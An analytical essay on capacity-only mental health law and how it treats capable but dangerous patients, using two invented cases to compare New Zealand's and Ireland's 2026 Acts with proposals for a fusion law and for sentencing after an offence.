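# Patients who have decision-making capacity but are dangerous to others under capacity-only mental health law

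## The patient and the legal background

Most countries allow doctors to detain some people with mental disorders in hospital and to treat them against their will. This power usually depends on risk, so a person with a mental disorder who is dangerous to themselves or others can lose the right to refuse treatment even if they fully understand what they are refusing. Since the 1990s, some lawyers and psychiatrists have argued that compulsion should be lawful only when the person lacks decision-making capacity. Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision and to communicate a choice. Some legislatures have begun to adopt this rule. The hard case for it is a patient who has capacity, refuses treatment and poses a serious risk to someone else.

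Two invented patients illustrate the problem. Mr A has schizophrenia. When he last went without medication, he became psychotic, losing touch with reality, and assaulted a stranger. Treatment has since restored his capacity. He accepts that he was ill, that he attacked the man and that it could happen again, but he refuses further medication because of its side effects. Mr B has a personality disorder, a lasting pattern of thinking, feeling and dealing with people that causes trouble for him and those around him. He is not psychotic and understands everything his psychiatrist tells him. He refuses the therapy on offer and threatens a former partner.

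### What the capacity test measures

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out the test of capacity in England and Wales. The person must be able to understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it for long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision by any means. Someone who cannot do one of these things because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain lacks capacity. New Zealand's *Mental Health Bill*, as the Health Committee reported it back to Parliament in April 2025, has nearly the same list adapted to mental health care, so the person must understand the options and the consequences of accepting or refusing them.

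The capacity test applies to one decision at one time. A patient may be able to decide about a blood test but not about heart surgery that same afternoon, and a week later may be able to decide about both. The law presumes capacity until an assessor shows otherwise, and a bad choice alone does not prove incapacity. The New Zealand Bill does not allow a finding of incapacity based solely on the poor outcomes of a person's decisions. Ireland's *Mental Health Act 2026* (Irish Statute Book, 2026) likewise forbids staff to treat patients as unable to decide merely because they decide unwisely.

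For Mr A, the decision is whether to keep taking an antipsychotic drug. The relevant information includes his diagnosis, the drug's benefits and side effects, the chance of relapse if he stops, and the assault. He can explain all this in his own words and remember it throughout the conversation. He also applies it to himself, which a person with schizophrenia may well fail to do. For example, a patient who can recite the facts about relapse but is certain that he has never been ill is not using those facts. Mr A knows that he has been ill. He weighs the risk of another episode against the daily burden of the drug and decides against taking it. His psychiatrist would weigh them differently, and so, presumably, would the stranger. But an assessor who found that Mr A lacked capacity for that reason would be judging the wisdom of his choice rather than his ability to make it.

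Mr B is easier to assess. No delusion stands between him and the facts. He can describe what the therapy involves, how much good it might do, and what could happen to his former partner, and then to him, if he turns it down. It may seem odd to credit a man who is threatening someone with sound decision-making, but the decision under assessment is his refusal of therapy, and he has the abilities he needs to make it. (Whether he would answer in court for hurting her is a question of criminal responsibility, which concerns his state of mind at the time of the act.)

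Both men pass the capacity test, but they are dangerous in different ways. Mr A is a risk to others mainly if he stops the drug and relapses. He would then probably lose capacity, so even a law that depends on incapacity could apply to him. The worry is that he may deteriorate unnoticed, or attack someone before a doctor has seen him. Mr B is dangerous while he has capacity, and no relapse is expected that would take it away.

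Some patients repeatedly regain capacity on medication, refuse it and relapse within days. Under the New Zealand Bill, the abilities needed for capacity count only if the person has them "on a sustained basis". That phrase seems to be aimed at brief lucid spells. If Mr A has been well for months, his abilities would still count.

### Risk-based law and capacity-only law

In general medicine, a refusal by a patient with decision-making capacity is final. A surgeon who thinks the refusal is disastrous may try to change the patient's mind, but may not operate without consent. A psychiatric diagnosis does not change this. In 1994 the High Court in England heard the case of C, a man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, who had gangrene and refused to let surgeons amputate his leg. The court found that he had capacity despite his illness and barred the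 doctors from amputating without his consent. If he had refused antipsychotic drugs with the same understanding, the Mental Health Act 1983 would have let his psychiatrists override his refusal.

That Act is an example of risk-based law, which permits detention for mental disorder plus risk to self or others, whether or not the person has capacity. New Zealand's *Mental Health (Compulsory Assessment and Treatment) Act 1992*, which Parliament has since voted to replace, is a particularly clear example. It defines mental disorder as an abnormal state of mind, marked by delusions or by disorders of mood, perception, volition or cognition, that either poses a serious danger to the health or safety of the person or of others, or seriously diminishes the person's capacity for self-care. "Capacity" here means the ability to look after oneself, and the definition does not refer to the ability to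 decide about treatment.

Because the abnormal state may be "intermittent", a doctor could argue that the definition covers Mr A even while he is well. Mr B's position is less certain and depends on whether his personality disorder amounts to a disorder of mood or volition. It would not help either man to prove that he understood his decision. According to New Zealand's Ministry of Health, about 6.2% of people in specialist mental health and addiction services were under the Act in 2022/23.

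Lawmakers have traditionally given two reasons for compulsion: the person's own good and the protection of other people. American lawyers trace the first to the *parens patriae* power, under which the state acts as guardian to those who cannot look after themselves, and the second to the police power, the state's general authority to keep the public safe. Statutes tend to join the two reasons with an "or", as the 1992 Act does, and a reader can easily miss how differently they work.

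Capacity matters a great deal when the reason for compulsion is the patient's own good, because it is hard to claim to judge that good better than someone who understands the same facts and can weigh them. It has no such bearing when the reason is the protection of others, since a stranger's injuries are the same whether or not the attacker could have made a sound decision about medication. Reformers who would allow compulsion only for people who lack capacity therefore have to explain what happens to the protection of others. Defenders of risk-based law have to explain why it singles out people with mental disorders when many dangerous people have none, which critics call discrimination.

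A capacity-only law permits compulsory psychiatric care only when the person lacks capacity to decide about that care, however great the risk to others. The New Zealand Bill follows this approach and requires a patient to meet three conditions: seriously impaired mental health, serious adverse effects that have occurred or are likely soon without care, and a lack of capacity caused by the impairment. Serious adverse effects include serious physical or psychological harm to others. Danger to others can therefore help meet the second condition but cannot replace the third, which neither Mr A nor Mr B would meet today. The Ministry said one of the Bill's aims was to ensure that people with decision-making capacity "are not compelled to receive mental health care". New Zealand Parliament's *Mental Health Bill* (2026) records the royal assent on 8 July 2026, which made the Bill the Mental Health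 Act 2026.

New Zealand's reform covers only mental health care, whereas a fusion law is a single capacity-only statute for treating both physical and mental illness without consent. The same rules would govern a patient who is delirious after a hip operation and keeps pulling out his drip, and a psychotic patient who will not take an antipsychotic. Doctors would treat both according to their best interests, the standard for decisions on behalf of someone who lacks capacity, which gives weight to that person's own values and wishes. Treatment without consent would no longer depend on danger. Doctors could therefore step in as soon as a patient lost capacity and needed treatment, which is sooner than many risk-based laws allow. They would have no power over a capable patient, however alarming his behaviour. Northern Ireland's legislature passed a statute of this type in 2016.

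Elsewhere reformers have kept risk as the basis of detention. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 tightens the safeguards around detention but still lets hospitals detain a patient who has capacity. Dalley, Woods and Crackett, in *Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*, expect the government to phase the Act in over ten years.

### Detention and treatment as separate powers

Compulsion covers two powers, detention (holding a person in a place) and compulsory treatment (treating a person without consent). Under the older mental health statutes of Britain, Australia and New Zealand, a patient whom the hospital may lawfully detain generally loses the right to refuse psychiatric drugs as well. A legislature can grant one power without the other, and the Irish Act of 2026 goes a long way towards separating the two.

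Its test for detention is based on risk and does not include capacity. A hospital may admit a person involuntarily if a mental disorder puts the life of the patient or another person at risk, or threatens immediate and serious harm to someone's health, and if admission is likely to reduce the risk or benefit the patient. A hospital may also involuntarily admit a patient who needs immediate care that only a hospital can give and that would materially help. After admission, however, capacity decides most questions of treatment. Staff may treat a patient without consent if they have assessed the patient as lacking capacity, within time limits and subject to any valid advance directive, and must generally stop if the patient regains capacity.

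There is one way round a capable refusal. The hospital can apply to the High Court for an order to treat the patient, and four conditions must hold together:

- The treatment is immediately necessary to protect another person's life, or necessary to protect another person's health from an immediate and serious threat.
- The patient requires it immediately.
- No safe and effective alternative exists.
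- The patient's own condition is likely to benefit.

An order lasts for up to three months, and the hospital can ask the court to renew it. This is a narrow risk exception, a clause in a capacity-based law that allows compulsion of a capable person who is dangerous. It applies only in an emergency, and Mr A's calm refusal while he is well is not one. He would probably fall outside the detention criteria too, since the Act defines mental disorder by its serious present effect on thinking, mood or judgement. The clause would matter more to a patient who was already ill and dangerous but could still understand and weigh the treatment on offer. The Act does not permit detention solely because of a personality disorder, which leaves Mr B to the police unless he develops some other illness. None of this had taken effect by July 2026, when the Law Society of Ireland's *Act ends criminal element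 in mental-health detention* (2026) described the coming changes.

### Before an offence and after one

How to respond to a capable person who refuses treatment varies with where that person is in the court process. Mr A could be at any of three stages, depending on what the authorities did about the assault.

Suppose the police took him to hospital, the hospital treated him, and he went home without being prosecuted. Because there is no charge or conviction against him, any power to hold or medicate him has to rest on his health or on what he may do in future. Most of the dispute about capacity-only law concerns this stage. Mr B is at this stage too, but a serious threat is itself a crime in many countries, so the police may not have to wait for him to carry it out.

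If a court convicted Mr A, his sentence gives the state a non-psychiatric reason to hold him. The remaining disputes are whether he may refuse medication during the sentence, whether he should serve it in a prison or a hospital, and what happens if he is just as dangerous when it ends.

The last possibility is that his illness prevented a conviction. The court may have returned an insanity verdict, a finding that he did the act but was not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. Or it may have found him unfit to plead, meaning that his mental condition left him unable to take part in a trial. New Zealand's Ministry of Health (2024) uses the term "forensic patients" for people in both groups and for prisoners transferred to hospital. A prisoner who recovers capacity and refuses treatment can go back to prison to finish the sentence, but a person acquitted as insane has no sentence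 to finish.

Neither an insanity verdict nor a finding of unfitness to stand trial settles whether the person has capacity now. An insanity verdict concerns his mental state at the time of the act, and Mr A could have recovered completely by the time the jury delivers it. Unfitness concerns his ability to take part in a trial, such as by following the evidence and instructing a lawyer. A man who cannot do those things may still be able to decide whether to take a tablet.

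### The competing answers

Supporters of a strict capacity-only rule would leave Mr A and Mr B to the criminal law, like any other capable person who might hurt someone. Others accept capacity as the general rule but would add a risk exception, so that a hospital could detain or treat a capable patient whose disorder makes him a serious danger to other people. A more radical proposal, disability-neutral preventive detention, would let the state hold anyone who is dangerous enough, with or without a mental disorder, to prevent future harm and in addition to any punishment for past offences. The last approach keeps incapacity as the sole ground for compulsion but counts the harm a refusal may do to others when assessing whether the person has the capacity to refuse.

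## The case for leaving the capable person to ordinary law

The strict capacity-only rule grew out of a complaint about unequal treatment. *Mental health legislation is now a harmful anachronism* (Szmukler and Holloway, 1998) argued that Britain no longer needed a mental health act, because one incapacity statute could cover every patient who was unable to decide about treatment, whether the cause was schizophrenia or a physical illness. Szmukler and Holloway, both psychiatrists at the Maudsley Hospital in London, wrote when the press was blaming "community care" for killings by people with a psychiatric history. They connected that alarm with a rise in compulsory admissions in England and Wales, from 20,600 in 1991–92 to 25,600 in 1994–95. The increase was 30% for men and 8% for women, which suggested to them that hospitals were responding to public demand for protection. They worried that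 doctors were using a health statute to hold people whom the public feared, though admission totals cannot prove this.

### The discrimination argument

Szmukler and Holloway objected both to how the law treats patients' refusals and to how it detains them. In steps, the argument about treatment is this:

1. A patient with decision-making capacity may refuse treatment for a physical illness, even if the refusal leads to death.
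2. Mental health law lets doctors override a refusal of psychiatric treatment by a patient with the same capacity.
3. Only a relevant difference between the two patients could justify the two rules, and the obvious candidate is that mental disorder takes away the ability to decide.
4. Many people with a mental disorder keep that ability.
5. Mental health law therefore discriminates against them.

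The argument about detention has a different starting point:

1. Some people with a mental disorder are dangerous to others, but most dangerous people do not have one.
2. Mental health law lets the state detain people with a mental disorder for harm they may do, before they have committed any offence.
3. The state may not do this to equally dangerous people who have no mental disorder.
4. The difference would be fair only if danger that comes with mental disorder were special in some way, for example because doctors could predict it better or treat it more easily.
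5. It is not special in these ways.
6. The law therefore discriminates, and to stop doing so it must allow preventive detention of anyone who is dangerous enough, or of no one.

The argument about treatment is hard to fault within its scope. Szmukler, Daw and Dawson, in *A model law fusing incapacity and mental health legislation* (2010), added that doctors already assess the capacity of people with mental disorders for many other legal purposes, and that research had found these assessments as reliable in mental illness as in physical illness. But a surgical patient who refuses an operation mainly harms himself, whereas Mr B's refusal of therapy may put his former partner in hospital. Respect for a capable person's choices about his own body does not settle whether other people must bear the harm that results. The case for leaving the two men to ordinary law therefore rests mainly on the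 argument about detention.

The argument is weakest in its claim that danger is no different when it accompanies mental disorder. Szmukler and Holloway gave no data on prediction, but suggested that habitual domestic violence linked to alcohol is at least as predictable as violence by psychiatric patients. They added that better prediction would still not justify a lower threshold for detention. On treatment, they argued that dangerous people without a mental illness might respond just as well to psychological or social help, and that hospitals still detain patients whose illness resists treatment, usually for longer.

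These replies show that the existing statutes do not single out people who can be treated. They are weaker against a narrower statute covering only patients whose illness causes the danger and whose treatment would remove it. If a course of tablets can stop Mr A attacking strangers, and nothing so simple exists for a violent drinker, that is a real difference. Supporters of the strict rule can answer that this difference affects how the state should help Mr A, but that he has as strong a claim as the drinker to remain at liberty until he does something wrong. I think a reader's view of the dispute will probably depend on whether they accept that answer.

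The argument is compatible with detaining all equally dangerous people or none of them, and Szmukler and Holloway did not choose between the two. They called for a public debate and said they were "not necessarily advocating" a general law on dangerousness. The strict rule follows only if a state should not lock people up for predicted harm when they have committed no offence. Most legal systems already accept that premise for people without a diagnosis. Supporters of the strict rule want it applied consistently, and anyone who would reject preventive detention for the violent drinker has to explain why it is acceptable for Mr B.

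Szmukler and Holloway also predicted that patients would seek help earlier if they had less reason to fear coercion, and that staff morale would improve once psychiatrists no longer had to act as agents of social control. They had no evidence for either prediction. But research on whether compulsory treatment works is also limited, with mixed results, according to the *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2022) that New Zealand's Ministry of Health prepared for the country's reform.

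### What a fusion law would still allow

The 2010 model law was an attempt to turn the argument into a statute for England and Wales. Szmukler, Daw and Dawson would permit compulsory care only if seven conditions held together:

- The person has an impairment or dysfunction of the mind.
- The person lacks capacity to decide about the care or treatment.
- The person needs it in their best interests.
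- The person objects to it, and the general authority that the statute gives for routine care does not cover it.
- No less restrictive course would achieve the same end.
- Treatment is available that is likely to improve the person's condition or prevent it from getting worse.
- Compulsion is a necessary and proportionate response to the risk of harm to the person or to anyone else.

Danger to others appears only in the final condition, where it helps to show that force is proportionate. It cannot substitute for a lack of capacity, so neither Mr A nor Mr B would qualify today.

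Once a patient has lost capacity, the draft does protect other people. Doctors may treat a patient for the safety of others if that is also in the patient's best interests, and the authors expected that it often would be. For example, a man who recovers from psychosis seldom wants to find that he injured his mother while he was ill. Staff may also respond to a threat that arises while they are treating a patient in his best interests, with treatment that is immediately necessary and proportionate to the likely harm.

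In an emergency, a reasonable belief that the person lacks capacity is enough to justify intervention. A preliminary examination can last up to 24 hours, and an initial assessment can last up to seven more days. A tribunal must then approve each further stage, first up to 28 days of assessment and then up to six months of compulsory treatment, in hospital or in the community.

For Mr A this might mean earlier treatment than he would get under a law that requires danger first. If he relapsed, his psychiatrist would need to show that he could no longer decide and that treatment was proportionate to the harm he faced, including any he might cause himself. Under the draft, a person also lacks capacity if he cannot reach a decision stable enough for others to act on. The draft requires him to "appreciate" how the relevant information applies to his own situation, which is less explicit in the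 Mental Capacity Act.

The authors made one exception to the capacity rule, for people whom a court has found insane or unfit to plead, though they expected very few of them to have capacity.

### What the state can do before an offence

A fusion law would leave the state with the same powers over Mr A and Mr B as it has over anyone else. In England and Wales these include offers of voluntary care, prosecution for threats, court orders protecting a particular person, and police powers. They are much more useful against Mr B than against Mr A.

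**Voluntary care.** Mr A has refused a drug, but he has not necessarily refused all contact with his doctors. His psychiatrist can offer a lower dose or a different antipsychotic, see him often, and agree with him on the early signs of relapse and whom his family should ring. While he is well, he could also write an advance directive asking the hospital to treat him as soon as those signs appear. Szmukler and Holloway mentioned such directives as a way to reconcile treatment without consent with the patient's autonomy. Mr A might well agree to one, because he accepts that the assault could happen again. But nobody can make him sign a directive or keep his appointments.

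Mr B can still have therapy if he changes his mind. If he does not, his psychiatrist can tell the police and the former partner about the threats, since General Medical Council guidance allows doctors to break confidentiality to protect others from a risk of death or serious harm. Detaining him in hospital would probably contain him without treating him, because talking therapy, unlike an injected antipsychotic, cannot be given to a patient who refuses to take part.

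Under the Offences against the Person Act 1861, a person who threatens to kill someone, intending them to fear that the threat will be carried out, commits an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years. If Mr B's threats fell short of that, repeating them could amount to harassment under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997.

Mr A has threatened nobody. The police might still charge him with the original assault, but he was psychotic when he did it, and the case could end in an insanity verdict. That would put him in the system for offenders instead of leaving him to ordinary law.

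**Restraining orders.** Even if Mr B has not been convicted, his former partner can ask a court for a non-molestation order under the Family Law Act 1996. The order could forbid him to contact or approach her, and breaching it is an offence with a maximum sentence of five years. If a criminal court tries him, it can impose a restraining order even if it acquits him.

An order of this kind protects a named person. Mr A's last victim was a stranger, and any future victim will probably be a stranger too, so the court has no identifiable person to protect.

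**Police powers.** Officers can arrest Mr B on suspicion of making threats. They can also arrest anyone to prevent an imminent breach of the peace, such as an assault, but must release the person once the danger has passed or take him before magistrates. These powers help in the short term but do not provide ongoing supervision. An officer who arrived in time to prevent an attack by Mr A would probably find him already psychotic. The officer could then start the emergency process under the model law, because there would be good reason to believe that Mr A had lost capacity.

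Ordinary law therefore deals fairly well with Mr B, provided that the police and prosecutors take a psychiatric patient's threats as seriously as anyone else's. It offers Mr A little while he is well. His safety and other people's depend on somebody noticing when he becomes unwell, so a capacity-only law still needs a service that watches for this.

### Objections and replies

The criminal law can step in before anyone is hurt, because threats, harassment, attempted crimes and breaches of court orders are all offences. But critics are right that it comes too late when a person gives no warning. Supporters of the strict rule have to accept that a psychiatrist who correctly foresaw an attack by a capable, silent patient could do nothing to stop it beyond warning people, whereas a risk-based law might have prevented it. They reply that the police are in the same position with every other dangerous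 person who has not yet broken the law. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, although it doesn't help the person who is attacked.

Opponents of fusion also dispute that psychiatric patients are unusual in this respect. Public health law can detain a person with infectious tuberculosis who understands the disease and refuses treatment, because of the risk to other people. Supporters of fusion answer that this law applies to everyone who poses the same risk of infection, whereas mental health law applies to only one group of those who pose a risk of violence. They add that the English authorities used the infection powers seven times in 2013–14, compared with more than 50,000 detentions for mental disorder.

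The number of people affected is irrelevant, since a rare injustice would still be an injustice. The disagreement is about which people to compare. If the relevant class is people likely to injure others, mental health law singles out a minority of them. If it is people whose illness endangers others and who could be treated for it, then the patient with tuberculosis and the patient with psychosis both belong in it, but the drinker does not. The principle of equal treatment does not determine which class to use. The tuberculosis case does establish that respect for a capable refusal has limits in ordinary medicine, and advocates of a risk exception can use that in their argument.

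Another objection is that a capacity-based law also discriminates. Under Article 14 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD) of 2006, a disability shall in no case justify depriving someone of liberty. The committee that monitors the convention rejects all tests of mental capacity because, in its view, they are applied to disabled people in a discriminatory way and then used to deny them equal recognition before the law. Critics argue that if the loss of decision-making ability is itself a disability, fusion makes disability central to the law and is further from the convention than the statutes it would replace.

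Supporters of fusion reply that, by this argument, doctors could never treat a patient with concussion or confusion after surgery against his objections. They point out that risk-based statutes name mental disorder as a ground for detention and need not consider the patient's wishes, while a fusion law covers anyone who cannot decide, whatever the cause, and gives weight to that person's values. I find this comparison convincing, but it does not make fusion compatible with the committee's reading of the CRPD. Reformers who rely on the convention to condemn existing law should not claim its full support for their own.

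Critics also expect a capacity threshold to delay treatment and so send more mentally ill people to prison, where they fare badly. Supporters expect earlier treatment, because families now often hear that a plainly ill relative has not yet done anything risky enough to be treated. Both could be right about different patients. Under a fusion law, someone who loses capacity early in a relapse, before becoming dangerous, would get help sooner, but someone who becomes dangerous while still able to decide would get it later or not at all. Supporters of fusion have conceded that more people with personality disorders who keep their capacity might go to prison instead of receiving forensic care (psychiatric care for offenders). They accept this as a consequence of treating Mr B like other people who make threats.

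Critics object that capacity can be partial and can change within an hour, which would make a legal power that depends on it unworkable. Supporters answer that hourly changes are typical of delirium and rare in psychosis, and that a law can require a person to have regained capacity for some time before a refusal counts. An advance directive can cover the remaining cases. These answers seem enough for most patients, though part of the difficulty remains in deciding how long the person must have had capacity again.

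The objection with the most political force is that supporters of fusion do not apply their own rule consistently. They would allow compulsory treatment of some capable people whom a court has found insane or unfit to plead, and so seem to admit that safety sometimes outweighs capacity. They reply that these people cannot go to prison, that they could be treated only if an effective treatment is available, and that the group is tiny. The exception weakens any claim that capacity is the only thing that matters. But it does not help much with Mr A or Mr B, because it requires proof that the person has already committed a serious act, and a prediction or a threat would not be enough.

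The expert committee that reviewed the Mental Health Act for the British government in 1999 reported that only a small minority wanted to leave capable but dangerous patients to the criminal justice system. Most of those who commented would put public safety first if the risk was serious and linked to a disorder that treatment could help. Supporters of fusion attribute this to public alarm about dangerous patients at the time, and note that a capacity-based law later gained wide support in Northern Ireland.

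### New Zealand's Mental Health Act 2026

New Zealand has adopted the strict rule for patients who have not come through the courts. Parliament gave the Mental Health Bill its final reading on 4 July 2026. It moved the start date from 1 July 2027, as in the Bill the Health Committee reported back, to 1 July 2028, according to the Mental Health and Wellbeing Commission's *Next steps for mental health law will be crucial*. Until then the risk-based Act of 1992 remains in force.

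Under the criteria as the Health Committee left them, danger to others is not enough for compulsory care if the person has capacity. New Zealand Parliament's website lists a substantive amendment paper that the mental health minister, Matt Doocey, released on 3 July, the day before the final reading. The enacted text may therefore differ in places, though neither Doocey's announcement nor the Commission's response mentions any change to the criteria.

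Under the committee's version, as published by New Zealand Legislation, neither criminal or antisocial behaviour nor refusal of mental health care can by itself amount to seriously impaired mental health. If Mr B's threats were the only sign of disorder, he would therefore not meet the first condition, and the question of his capacity would not arise. The committee also made smaller changes in the same direction. The Bill had aimed to protect the safety of patients and "all other New Zealanders", and the committee replaced the last phrase with "their communities". It also added a principle called "dignity of risk", under which compulsory care should recognise a person's right to take reasonable risks for personal growth and quality of life.

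Mr A would come within the Act only after a relapse. According to the New Zealand Parliament's *Legislative Statement*, which officials prepared for the first reading in October 2024, a first assessment could then last up to six hours and a second up to 19 days, after which the Family Court could order six or twelve months of care in hospital or in the community. The decision-maker must recheck the criteria at every step, and a patient who no longer meets them must be released immediately. After a lasting recovery, Mr A could therefore go home and stop his tablets, as he can now say he intends to.

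He could also plan for this. The Bill lets people write directives about future compulsory care, including care they do not consent to, and officials described a duty on decision-makers to follow them. A directive that asked for early treatment would make Mr A safer to live near. One that refused all antipsychotics would extend his present refusal to his next episode, and how far it would bind a hospital depends on the exceptions in the final Act.

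Ministers and officials said little in public about dangerous people who have capacity. In the disclosure statement on New Zealand Legislation, officials listed the safety of others among the Bill's aims, along with not compelling people with capacity to receive care. These aims conflict in a case like Mr B's, and the criteria give priority to capacity. The officials' only explanation was that compulsion should be reasonable and proportionate. Doocey's statement on the day the Bill passed, reproduced in full in LiveNews.co.nz's *Biggest mental health law change in over 30 years* (2026), covers seclusion, mothers and babies, advocacy and electroconvulsive therapy, but not this issue. The government seems to have adopted the rule without arguing publicly for its most controversial consequence.

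Some campaigners wanted New Zealand's Mental Health Bill to go further. Sarah Gordon, a Waikato University academic who has used mental health services herself, told Ruth Hill of RNZ in December 2024 that there should be no place for compulsory care, and that the Bill still let clinicians override patients. The Mental Health Foundation, a charity, asked Parliament to separate the civil rules from those for offenders, so that the civil part could later merge into a general capacity law. Cabinet had ruled out "general mental health legislation" before officials compared the options, according to the Ministry of Health, so a fusion law of this kind was never considered.

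One civil power is hard to reconcile with the capacity rule. A court can declare a patient "restricted", on application by the Director of Mental Health, if the patient poses an unacceptable risk of seriously endangering another person. Restricted patients face stricter rules on leave and release, similar to those for offenders. Only patients already in compulsory care can be restricted, so the power cannot be used on Mr B. It might affect Mr A if he became restricted during a relapse and then recovered. The New Zealand Parliament document provides both for the immediate release of patients who no longer meet the criteria and for tighter control of restricted patients, and it is not clear which provision would prevail.

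People sent by the courts come under separate rules, and capacity does not decide whether they are released. The Criminal Procedure (Mentally Impaired Persons) Act 2003 sets the tests for their entry and exit, and the Bill leaves those tests in that Act. Officials stated that these patients would not automatically be released if they did not meet the compulsory care criteria. Before releasing a patient, decision-makers must be satisfied that detention is no longer necessary to safeguard the patient's interests and the safety of others.

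A new tribunal replaces the Minister of Health in deciding on long leave and discharge. It has up to four members, including a lawyer and a specialist in forensic mental health. The old process gave patients no chance to be heard, but the new one does. The tribunal must also weigh public safety and the views of victims. The Attorney-General keeps a role where the patient was unfit to stand trial.

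Mr A's legal position would therefore depend heavily on whether the police chose to charge him after the assault. If they took him to hospital without charging him, he could refuse his medication and go home once he recovered. If they charged him and a court found him insane and sent him to a secure hospital, he could still have to persuade a tribunal that it was safe to release him, even if he were just as well and understood his illness just as clearly.

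## What happens after an offence under a fusion law

New Zealand will not use capacity to decide when to release patients whom the courts have sent to hospital. Supporters of fusion want capacity to govern treatment after an offence as well. *Offenders with a Mental Impairment Under a 'Fusion Law'* (Szmukler, 2020) sets out what courts, hospitals and prisons would do under such a law. Szmukler was responding to the criticism of fusion that he thought caused the most alarm, which was that it would leave the public unprotected.

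He objects to how long existing law can restrict a patient's liberty, as well as to how it handles treatment. A court in England and Wales that convicts someone with a mental disorder can make a hospital order instead of passing a sentence. The hospital can renew the order indefinitely, though the patient can appeal to a tribunal after six months and then once a year. If the court thinks the public needs protection from serious harm, it can add a restriction order. The patient then usually leaves hospital only on conditions, and the authorities can recall him if they think he has become a risk again. The patient may lose some or all of his liberty for far longer than a person without a disorder who did the same thing. By Szmukler's count, only Italy, Croatia and Portugal limit a hospital order to the length of a prison sentence for a similar offence. But Italy's conditions on discharged patients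 can last long afterwards, and Portugal allows repeated two-year extensions.

Szmukler proposed that court orders should not authorise treatment that an offender with capacity refuses. He also proposed that the total time an offender with a mental impairment spends in hospital, in prison and under supervision should not exceed the whole sentence of a comparable offender without an impairment. By "comparable" he meant convicted of a similar offence of similar seriousness, judged for example by the harm done and the degree of blame.

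### The route after a conviction

For a serious offence, the scheme would work like this:

1. The court convicts the offender and fixes the maximum period by reference to the usual sentence.
2. If he lacks capacity to decide about treatment, and treatment is in his best interests, the court sends him to hospital, where doctors may treat him without consent.
3. If he has capacity, he goes to hospital only if he agrees to treatment. Otherwise he goes to prison, and he can still move to hospital later if he changes his mind.
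4. A patient who regains capacity, and keeps it long enough for doctors to regard it as stable, may refuse further treatment. He then goes to prison or leaves under a supervision order.
5. A parole board with psychiatric members decides when he can leave hospital or prison for the community.
6. When the period runs out, the criminal court's power over him ends. If he lacks capacity at that point and needs treatment, doctors must use the same civil procedure as for any other patient.

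Courts could also hand a case over to the civil system at the start, but Szmukler thought this unlikely after a serious offence.

Protecting the public would depend mainly on the supervision order. The offender would have to meet regularly with a social worker or probation officer with mental health expertise. If this supervisor noticed signs of relapse or of a significant risk of reoffending, a mental health assessment would be compulsory. The supervisor would also help with treatment, housing, training and work. The court could add the conditions it uses for other offenders, such as a ban on going to a particular place, but the order could not require him to take medication. If he broke its conditions without a good excuse, he would go back to court, which could impose a curfew, an electronic tag or time in custody. The order would not suit offenders who could not understand its terms.

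*A model law fusing incapacity and mental health legislation* (2010) included a hospital order with a concurrent sentence. The sentence runs while the patient is in hospital, and he serves the rest of it if he withdraws his consent. A court could also order treatment without a sentence, but a doctor would have to end that order once the patient regained capacity. The paper discussed, but left out of its draft, an order for hospital treatment for a limited term in proportion to the offence, during which doctors could treat the patient even if he had capacity. It called this a pragmatic response to the public's demand that serious offenders be detained for a proportionate time, but favoured keeping incapacity as the reason for compulsion.

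### Mr A with a five-year sentence

Suppose that a court convicts Mr A of the assault. This is possible even though he was psychotic, because the insanity defence is narrow and illness does not automatically meet it. Of the people with schizophrenia who committed a homicide in England between 2005 and 2015, the courts convicted 34% of murder and gave 41% a custodial sentence, according to figures that Szmukler cites. Suppose also that a man without a disorder would get five years for the same assault and serve half in custody and half under supervision. (The real proportion varies by offence and country.)

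Mr A lacks capacity when the court sentences him, so he goes to hospital and his doctors treat him without consent. After eight months he has regained capacity, and his doctors are satisfied that this will last. He then refuses further medication, and they must stop giving it to him.

He has 52 months of his sentence left, 22 of them in the custodial half. If the parole board thinks he is too dangerous to release, he goes to prison for up to 22 months and then spends 30 months under supervision. If the board thinks supervision can manage the risk, it can release him straight away under supervision for up to 52 months.

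The weak point of this arrangement is that Mr A goes to prison when he improves. He has done nothing wrong since his conviction, and he would have stayed in hospital if he had remained ill. The Butler Committee, which reviewed the law on mentally abnormal offenders for the British government in 1975, considered a similar combination of hospital and sentence and thought it illogical to send a patient to prison because he had improved. Szmukler's scheme can be defended on the grounds that Mr A is serving the sentence any other man would serve for that assault, and that his eight months in hospital already count towards it. But prison may be worse for him than for the other man. Szmukler accepted that colleagues were right to worry about this, and that the number of prisoners with mental disorders would probably rise. He wanted prisons to adapt to them.

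Mr A would also be under some pressure to agree to treatment, since it might get him out sooner. Szmukler considered only the danger that an offender would agree cynically to win early release, and hoped that staff would notice this from the way he took part. But a man with good reasons for refusing a drug might also take it to avoid prison. Parole boards put similar pressure on other prisoners to attend courses, so the scheme does not treat Mr A worse than them in this respect. His consent would still be less free than that of a patient who faced no sentence.

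Under supervision, he would be in a safer position than he was before the assault. If he stopped sleeping and began to suspect his neighbours, his officer should notice at the next review, and he would have to see a psychiatrist. If he had lost capacity, he could be returned to hospital against his will before he hurt anyone. If he still had capacity, he would stay in the community under the same conditions. Supervision therefore provides the monitoring that a capacity-only law needs, but it would last no more than the 52 months. When it ended, he could stop seeing everyone, and if he was well, no one could require him to do anything.

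The court could plan for this with an extended sentence, which adds a period of supervision for an offender who is likely to remain dangerous. In England the extension can last up to five or eight years, depending on the offence, and in the gravest cases a judge can pass a life sentence instead. Szmukler would make these sentences available on the same terms for offenders with and without a mental impairment. He warned that a judge might think Mr A dangerous simply because he has schizophrenia, so he wanted evidence of exactly what the risk was, how the illness contributed to it and how it might lead to harm.

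A judge has to impose an extended sentence at the original sentencing. Mr A would still be psychotic then, and nobody would know how well he would respond to treatment or whether he would refuse it once he recovered. The judge would have to predict both. If the judge guessed wrongly, the court could not lengthen the sentence later, because imposing a further period on Mr A at the end of his term for refusing a drug would be the kind of discrimination the scheme was meant to remove.

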